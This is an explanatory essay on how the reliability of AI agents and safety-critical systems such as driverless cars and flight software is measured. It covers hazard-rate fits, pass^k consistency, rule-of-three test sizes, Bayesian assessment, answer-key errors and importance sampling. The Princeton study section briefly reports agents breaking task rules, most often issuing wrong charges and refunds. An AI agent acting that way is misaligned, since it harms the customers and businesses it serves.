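Suppose an agent completes tasks that take a person time T half the time, and its chance of failing is the same in each minute of a task. It would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as T, 90 percent on tasks a seventh as long, 99 percent on tasks 1/69 as long and 99.9 percent on tasks 1/693 as long. Each further nine divides the length by about ten. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

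Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

There were already signs that the real curve was flatter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, found that the tasks agents could complete 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50 percent of the time, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. The gap was even larger for people. On METR's chart, they succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of those lasting 12 hours, where a constant hazard predicts 0.4 percent.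 (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, which is the right figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier errors, or that the chart mixes people of different ability.

### Other curves through the same data

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds with probability T/(T + t), where t is the task's length and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. On each attempt the agent is either good enough for the task or not, and the model includes no minute-by-minute chance of failure.

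In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

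The choice of curve makes little difference at 80 percent but a great deal at 99.9 percent. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, the three curves give these lengths:

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Difficulty rating | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
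| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

With k = 0.6, each further nine divides the task length by about 46 instead of ten. The 0.07 seconds in the bottom row is too short for a real task, so that row mostly shows how far the Weibull curve extends beyond the data. METR wrote that its set of tasks was too small to measure lengths confidently even at 95 percent. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent length at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve gives, although both fit the data about equally well. He calls lengths at 99 percent "deeply uncertain". The ratios of 1/69 and 1/693 are convenient for rough reasoning, but the true lengths could easily be much shorter.

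### Does the risk really fall as a task goes on?

An agent's measured hazard can fall as tasks get longer just because some tasks are harder than others, even if its hazard on each task is constant. A falling hazard therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent which survives the first few minutes has understood the task and will probably finish it. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of them and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 27 percent lower on 15-minute tasks than on tasks of almost no length. But it is only 4 percent lower on tasks of four and a quarter hours than on four-hour tasks, because at those lengths nearly all the successes are on the easier kind.

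Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind METR fits cannot rule out a hazard that rises during each task, no matter how much data they are fitted to.

Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the rate of two successes in a row should match the single-run success rate on tasks twice as long. A match at less than twice the length suggests that the hazard rises during a task, and a match at more than twice the length suggests that it falls. In METR's records, Zhao found no case where the multiple was clearly above two. It was clearly below two for the five best models in METR's first release. The result was weaker in the second release, where it held for three of the five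 leading models that Zhao could test on runs from separate batches. It held for none of ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people.

Zhao's test assumes, among other things, that a ten-minute task behaves like the first ten minutes of a longer one. METR never ran the same task at several lengths, so nobody can check this assumption with its data. As tasks get longer, their difficulty for the agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to complete them.

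*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of steps within the same family of tasks, over 10,664 runs. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, in which strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Short tests would not reveal such a cliff. For many repetitive tasks, p^n seems to be a good first approximation of the success rate, where p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps.

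### Average success and consistency

A system with an average success rate of 80 percent may be erratic, succeeding on every task with probability 0.8 independently each time, or steady, always solving the same 80 percent of tasks and never the rest. Telling which kind it is requires running each task more than once.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced a measure that can. It is called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If the agent solves task i with probability p_i, then

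pass^k = average of p_i^k

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p_i)^k

| System | One run | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 17% | 99.9997% |
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The steady system is usually easier to make safe. Its developers can find the tasks it fails, fix those failures or send the tasks to a person, and trust it with the rest. The erratic system can pass a task in eight tests and still have a one in five chance of failing it the next time, so its developers can't list the tasks that are safe to give it.

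This depends on someone recognizing the bad tasks in advance. If they are scattered among many rare kinds of task, the steady system fails on cases nobody has tested, and retrying never helps. The erratic system is excellent when a reliable check can reject bad answers before they do harm, because it almost always gets at least one of eight attempts right.

Real agents fall between erratic and steady. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of retail tasks in one run and 25 percent in eight runs in a row. The eight-run figure would have been 2 percent for an erratic system, whose runs are independent, and 61 percent for a steady one, which gets the same result on a task every time. METR's agents also lean towards steadiness. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded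 or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how AI agents fail, as well as how often. It uses four dimensions of reliability taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and a robust one copes with faults and changes of wording. A predictable agent indicates when it is likely to be wrong. A safe agent, in the paper's narrow sense, breaks few rules and does little harm when it breaks them.

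In the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first version, in February 2026, covered 14 models released over 18 months. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

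Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules. They scored twelve measures from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives these ranges across the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks:

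| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
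| Predictability | Confidence matches average success | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Both combined (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

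Their main finding is that reliability has lagged behind capability. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents mostly handled broken tools well, but some lost accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Newer models are much better at estimating their average success, but on GAIA they are no better than before at identifying which tasks they got wrong, which is what a person needs to know when deciding whether to check the work. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

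How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the lag is measured. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, while the reliability score has a much narrower range, from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score starts high partly because an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The best accuracy closes 76 percent of the gap between the worst agent and a perfect result, and the best reliability score closes 58 percent, so the lag is modest by this measure.

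The measures also aren't as independent of accuracy as Rabanser and colleagues intend. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent with 80 percent accuracy must therefore average at least 0.36 across tasks, while one with 50 percent can score zero. This formula corrects an earlier version, which gave zero to any task whose five runs didn't all have the same outcome, so the range of 30 to 75 percent that the group published in February is out of date. The group also closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers.

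The newest models in the final version, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA these two were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 0.79 on one benchmark, and 79.5 percent and 0.89 on the other.

In *New Paper*, their blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. High enough accuracy would make the other measures unimportant, but they think high-stakes autonomous work would need three to five nines of accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They also acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because, in line with Karpathy's rule, they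 expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

Results for later models suggest that consistency can improve quickly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is also in the Princeton study, succeeded on 46 percent of single runs, but its pass^20 was only 12 percent. It solved 44 tasks every time, never solved 77, and had mixed results on the rest, about three-quarters of the total. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, succeeded on 58 percent of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47 percent, much closer to the steady system. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48 percent.

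Not every recent model has made this gain. Kimi K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, but it solved only 18 percent in all 20 runs (its pass^20). A model can also be consistent because it fails every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in a group labeled "divert". Even Astra's 58 percent success rate on single runs of the business tasks is only about 0.4 of a nine.

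## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

AI agents still fail so often that a few hundred tasks are enough to measure their reliability, but a system that rarely fails is much harder to measure. The trial of simulated business tasks ran 507 tasks 20 times each, or 10,140 runs, and even an agent that never failed would have demonstrated only about three and a half nines of reliability. Human drivers achieve almost eight nines per mile when only deaths count as failures.

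### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability f on each trial, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. When f is small, this is very close to e^(−fn). The 95 percent confidence bound is the value of f at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

e^(−fn) = 0.05, so fn = ln 20 ≈ 3

After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below f thus takes about 3/f trials without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/f, and if two occur, it rises to about 6.3/f.

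A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate itself takes more data because the tester has to see failures. If a test produces x failures, the standard deviation of that count is about √x, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. A margin of 20 percent therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures, and a margin of 10 percent requires about 384.

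| Nines to show | Trials with no failure | Trials for an estimate within 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 9,600 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 6 | 3 million | 96 million |
| 8 | 300 million | 9.6 billion |

Each additional nine takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate, even if Karpathy's rule holds and developers can achieve it with no more work than the previous one.

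### Test miles for a driverless car

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this arithmetic in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the 2025 rate of 1.10. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any known test fleet at the time, would cover about 22 million miles a year by driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour.

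| What the test has to show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than this, if it has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
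| The car is 20 percent better than people | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row is 3/f and the middle row 96/f. For the bottom row, let H be the human rate and A the improvement, here 0.2. The miles required are

n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H)

The 1.645 allows at most a 5 percent chance of passing a car that is no safer than human drivers. The 0.842 allows at most a 20 percent chance of failing a car that is 20 percent safer. If the testers accept an even chance of missing that improvement, the 0.842 becomes zero and the required distance falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. Because A is squared, smaller improvements take far more driving to prove. Showing that a car is 5 percent safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years with the same fleet.

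The test in the top row requires only 275 million miles, but it allows no deaths, so cars safer than human drivers would often fail it. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5 percent chance of passing. One twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 75 percent chance.

How long the test takes depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. They would need about five years for the 11 billion. Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, but putting 10,000 on public roads is already a commercial launch, so a regulator can't use the results to decide whether to allow one. The 11-billion-mile test would also involve about 99 deaths if the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, compared with about 124 if people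 drove the same distance.

Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic because they treat the rate for human drivers as known. That rate changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Many crashes also go unreported, and one estimate they cite puts the true crash rate at about twice the reported one. A driverless car whose owner reports every collision, even minor ones, would therefore look worse compared with human drivers than it is.

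### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

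The limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner is ten times looser, at one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a design meets this limit takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes would fly only about 90 million hours in its whole working life.

One alternative might be to fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each repair, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failing on an input had dropped from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six bugs. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate about fourfold, so the program would meet the flight computer's target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs they examined, the last bug would take between 45,000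 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But the teams may make similar mistakes. If those mistakes cause two versions to fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

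Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. Suppose nobody knows anything about the failure rate f beforehand, and represents this with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability density for f is t·e^(−ft). The chance of surviving another s hours is then

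∫ t·e^(−ft) · e^(−fs) df = t/(t + s)

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of running for another ten. For a 95 percent chance of surviving the next s hours, it needs a clean record 19 times as long as s.

The even chance depends on the flat prior, which is very pessimistic about carefully built machines. A flat prior over rates from zero to one failure per hour gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that the rate is below one per billion hours. Engineers who have spent years checking a flight computer know more than this prior assumes, but it is hard to say how much more.

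In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on two reactions to their argument. Some engineers refuse to put probabilities on design faults because they think it is easy to fool oneself with the numbers. Others use the argument to defend the aviation practice of demanding a tiny failure probability and then certifying the software by other means. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, replying that any dispute over which development practices are safer is about how often accidents will happen, so it needs probabilities. Where the evidence falls short, they would rather regulators admitted it and openly decided whether to accept the risk.

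They also deny having set a universal limit on what anyone can prove, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although others often say they did. What a test can show depends on the system and the money available. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, which takes 30 million test demands without a failure to show. The one proposed for a later British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion, which takes 3 billion.

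### What evidence from before the test can add

Bayesian statistics can take into account what engineers already know. Before the test, an assessor states how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities with the results. When failures are very rare, though, the test changes the probabilities little, so the answer depends heavily on the ones the assessor started with. Nobody can fully justify those starting probabilities for failure rates down to one in a billion.

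Conservative Bayesian inference tries to deal with this. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend. Mathematicians then search all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favorable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND example. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, the makers' target, which they set at a hundredth of the human rate H. The worst case puts the good cars exactly at ε and the bad ones just above H, where they are most likely to survive the test. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is good are

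θ/(1 − θ) × e^((H − ε)n)

Being 95 percent confident means odds of 19 to 1, so the test needs

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (H − ε)

An assessor whose prior confidence θ is 10 percent needs 476 million miles of testing. At 50 percent, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. At 90 percent, it falls to 69 million, a quarter of the RAND figure, and at 95 percent no test driving is needed.

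The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so the saving is real only if the initial 90 percent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely. Engineers could check such a system by traditional methods if it contains no machine learning. They would also look at how many similar systems proved safe after passing the same checks, but a new technology has only a short track record.

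Under this method, no amount of clean driving can support a claim that the death rate is below ε, because the method assumes the worst case, in which even the good cars have a death rate of exactly ε. If the assessor can defend only the belief that the car is probably 100 times safer than human drivers, no test will persuade them that it is 200 times safer.

When people die during the test, the conservative method requires many more miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a fleet with 43 deaths must have driven to show that it is at least 20 percent safer than human drivers. The answer is 6.4 billion miles with a flat prior and 79 billion with their method, starting from 90 percent confidence.

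Much of that gap comes from an extra assumption, that no car can have a death rate below one per million billion miles. With 43 deaths, the worst case puts the good cars at that floor, where so many deaths would be almost impossible. The estimate is meant to be cautious, but it depends on this floor, which nobody has measured. Raising the floor to one per thousand billion miles would cut the required testing from 79 billion miles to about 45 billion.

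The worst-case prior also depends on which measure of reliability is being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one measure's worst case to assess another can make a system look too safe. Salako and Muhammad have since worked out the worst case for the measure Littlewood and Strigini asked about, the chance of running without failure in future, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

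Simple software can justify more confidence than these results allow. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but little evidence of any particular failure rate. A program with a 90 percent chance of being fault-free has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing, however long it runs, so the even-odds result doesn't apply to it. This argument might suit a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules it out for driving software because such software depends on imperfect machine learning.

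### What breaks the calculation

These calculations assume that the system stays the same during testing. Driverless cars get regular software updates, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. If RAND's 100 cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. That is enough to show a death rate below one per 600,000 miles, which is more than two nines short of human drivers.

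When an update changes little, it seems wasteful to discard the miles driven by the old version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of that record still counts if the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. It needs 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99 percent certain, and 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent certain.

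The last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the old version started with 90 percent confidence that it met the makers' target, while the new one has only an 80 percent chance of being as good as the old. An enormous clean record for the old version can even make things worse, because the safer the old version looks, the more plausible it becomes that the new one is less safe. The same figures apply when a car moves to a new city. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road testing of its own.

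The mix of situations can also change while the car stays the same. Suppose a car causes 1 death per 100 million miles on easy roads and 10 on hard ones. If nine-tenths of its test miles are easy, its measured rate will be about 1.9. In service on an even mix of roads, its rate will be 5.5, nearly three times as high. More test miles on the original mix would make the 1.9 estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5.5.

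The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. If an agent always gets the same result on a given task, running each of the business trial's 507 tasks 20 times provides only 507 independent trials. If it passed them all, the bound would be 3/507, which corresponds to 2.2 nines instead of three and a half. Similarly, a safe mile adds little evidence when it comes right after another safe mile on the same empty highway.

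*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that, surprisingly, seeing some failures can allow confidence in a system to eventually approach certainty if an assessor suspects that the trials depend on one another. To such an assessor, an unbroken run of successes might just be one long lucky streak. A failure followed by a return to success shows that the results can change, so later successes count for more. More failures, especially several in a row, still increase the amount of testing needed.

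People can also spoil a test by choosing when to stop. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver, and its makers restart the count after every death. Each attempt to drive 275 million miles without a death has a 5 percent chance of success, so one will eventually succeed, on average after 1.7 billion miles and 19 deaths. If the makers then publish only the final 275 million miles, the car seems to have passed the test at 95 percent confidence.

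They can avoid this by fixing the length of the test in advance, or by using a method designed for repeated looks at the data. A Bayesian calculation on the full record gives the same answer regardless of why they stopped, but it also goes wrong if they leave out the earlier deaths. A genuine repair justifies a new count, but the makers must show that the repair worked, and not treat every crash as a fault they have just fixed.

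### Errors in the answer key

Fast computers have removed some of the old limits by letting engineers run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the limit then becomes how far the test equipment and the method of checking results can be trusted. If the check catches only a fraction d of failures, n trials without a recorded failure support an upper bound of 3/(dn) on the failure rate. Missing half the failures therefore doubles the bound compared with catching them all.

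It can be hard to judge whether a driving decision was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation that could be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also find that a log that records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

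In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. They assume the reviewers label every decision correctly. If the reviewers mislabeled one decision in 10,000, the log would contain about five wrong labels and only four real failures.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Let e be the share of questions for which the answer key is wrong. A system that answers such a question correctly loses the mark, so its measured failure rate is roughly

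f + e

If the answer key is wrong on 1 percent of questions, even a perfect system scores only 99 percent and appears to have two nines. A system with three nines scores about 98.9 percent and one with five nines about 99.0 percent, although the second fails a hundred times less often.

Real answer keys can be much worse than that. The Princeton researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because of errors. If each of those errors had caused a correct agent to be marked wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 52 percent on the full set.

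Bad answer keys can also make a system look better than it is, because developers may blame its last few errors on the benchmark and stop investigating them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. On the cleaned versions, leading models of the time still failed some simple tasks, including elementary-school math word problems. The failures also followed previously unidentified patterns, which would be hard to spot among errors caused by a bad key.

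Subtracting the key's error rate, e, from the score doesn't help much, because someone first has to measure e very precisely. Suppose the key is wrong on 1 percent of questions and the system fails on 0.1 percent. Estimating the system's failure rate to within 20 percent requires knowing e to within 0.02 percentage points. Experts would have to check about 960,000 answers, ten times as many as the test would need with a perfect key.

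Checking only the questions where the system and the key disagree takes much less work. In a test of 100,000 questions, that would be about 1,100 questions, of which about 100 would be real failures. But this check misses any question on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the key, which could easily happen if the system saw the flawed benchmark in training. If a system repeats a tenth of the errors in a key that is wrong on 1 percent of questions, the check misses failures on 1 in 1,000 questions. The test then can't support a claim of more than three nines, however many questions it contains.

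## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Road tests of very low failure rates can take centuries, so developers do much of their testing in simulation, where nobody gets hurt and thousands of computers can drive at once. But plain random simulation is expensive too. If each run fails with probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures. The relative error e, taken here as one standard deviation, is 1/√(Np), so the number of runs needed is

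N ≈ 1/(pe²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in 100 million to within 10 percent takes 10 billion runs. If each run takes a minute on one processor, that is about 19,000 years of processor time, and engineers would have to repeat the runs for each new version of the software. They can use far fewer runs, but only by assuming something about where the failures are or how they are distributed.

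### Making dangerous situations common

Importance sampling fills the simulation with dangerous situations and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything that happens around the car in one run, including each move by other road users. Real traffic produces x with probability P(x). The tester picks another distribution, q(x), in which danger is common, draws n runs from it and calculates

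p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(x_i) × P(x_i)/q(x_i)

where I is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction P/q is the likelihood ratio. It shrinks the weight of each crash by as much as the tester inflated the chance of that run.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases, so its crash rate is one in a million trips. The tester puts a dangerous cut-in into half the runs, which gives each resulting crash a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. A test of 1,000 runs produces about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 14 percent. Plain simulation would need about 50 million runs to get the same relative error.

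Now suppose the car also can't see unlit trailers. It meets one on 1 trip in 100,000 and always hits it, so the true crash rate is 11 in a million. The tester doesn't know this and leaves the other 500 runs as ordinary trips. The chance that any of them includes an unlit trailer is only 0.5 percent. In 199 tests out of 200, the tester sees about 50 crashes, all after cut-ins, and reports a rate eleven times too low with a margin of only 14 percent. In the remaining test, a single trailer crash with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate up to about one in 500. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests matches the true rate, even though hardly any single test gives the right answer.

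The method requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a crash is possible. If the tester puts a cut-in into every run and never includes a trailer, the estimate will be wrong even on average.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, made importance sampling work in traffic with many vehicles. They trained a neural network to choose which dangerous maneuver a nearby car should make and when, while the other cars behaved as in recordings of real traffic. Most moments of driving contain no danger, so they trained the network only on the critical ones, which removed 99.3 percent of the time steps in one comparison.

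On a simulated 400-meter stretch of highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 6 million ordinary runs and about 1 in 310 runs against the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent took 190 million ordinary runs but only 91,000 against the trained traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic into its software. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million ordinary runs. These results are the source of the often-quoted speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

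The researchers could check the highway estimate because they also ran 234 million ordinary simulations. The same check would take far too many simulations for a failure rate a thousand times lower, where the method would be most useful. The check mattered because another version of their training method made crashes more and more common in training, yet produced a test that underestimated the true crash rate.

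Yang, Mittal and colleagues later applied the idea to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They alter a copy of the model so that it often produces the rare output, sample from the copy and reweight the results. They tested this on more than 300 events in two small models, whose probabilities, as low as one in a billion, they could verify independently. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the work of altering the model. With 128 samples per estimate, the error for these events still reached a factor of about 16 at the 95th percentile, or 1.2 nines, so the method can distinguish six nines of reliability from nine but not eight from nine.

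A few enormous weights are the usual sign that q is a poor choice, but Yang and colleagues point out that this sign can fail to appear. If the altered model rarely takes some route to the event, that route's huge weight doesn't appear in the sample, and the estimate looks stable. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a simple problem with three separate failure regions. A sampler that stayed too close to the failures it had already found missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Spreading the samples more widely made that region easier to find.

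Another precaution is to draw some test runs from normal operation. The Norwegian certification company DNV explains one such procedure in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The procedure comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich and colleagues, 2026). The tester first trains a computationally light statistical model to estimate roughly where safe behavior ends. The tester then draws part of the runs from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal operation, and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability. In trials on a car following another and on a drone holding its height, the bounds were tighter than those from plain simulation.

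The ordinary runs limit how large a weight can get. If they make up half the test, no crash can have a weight above 2. But they don't find unknown dangers any faster than plain simulation. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary runs without a crash in the trailer example rule out only hidden dangers that cause a crash more than about once in 170 trips.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so another approach is to count them and extrapolate to the crash rate. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a crash and records how close each encounter came to a collision, in seconds. It logs 1,000 encounters within 2 seconds of a collision, 100 within 1.5 seconds and 10 within 1 second. Each half-second cuts the count tenfold. If that pattern continues down to zero seconds, the fleet will average 0.1 crashes per million miles, or one per 10 million.

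The estimate depends heavily on the last few counts. If chance had produced 14 encounters within 1 second instead of 10, continuing the trend from the last two counts would give 0.27 crashes per million miles, nearly three times the estimate with 10.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some justification for extrapolating. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the data looks like. But a particular record may not reach far enough into the tail for this to hold. The tester also has to assume that crashes come from the same process as near misses. A car that brakes late for pedestrians will have many near misses before it hits anyone, but a car that can't see unlit trailers may drive into the first one in its lane.

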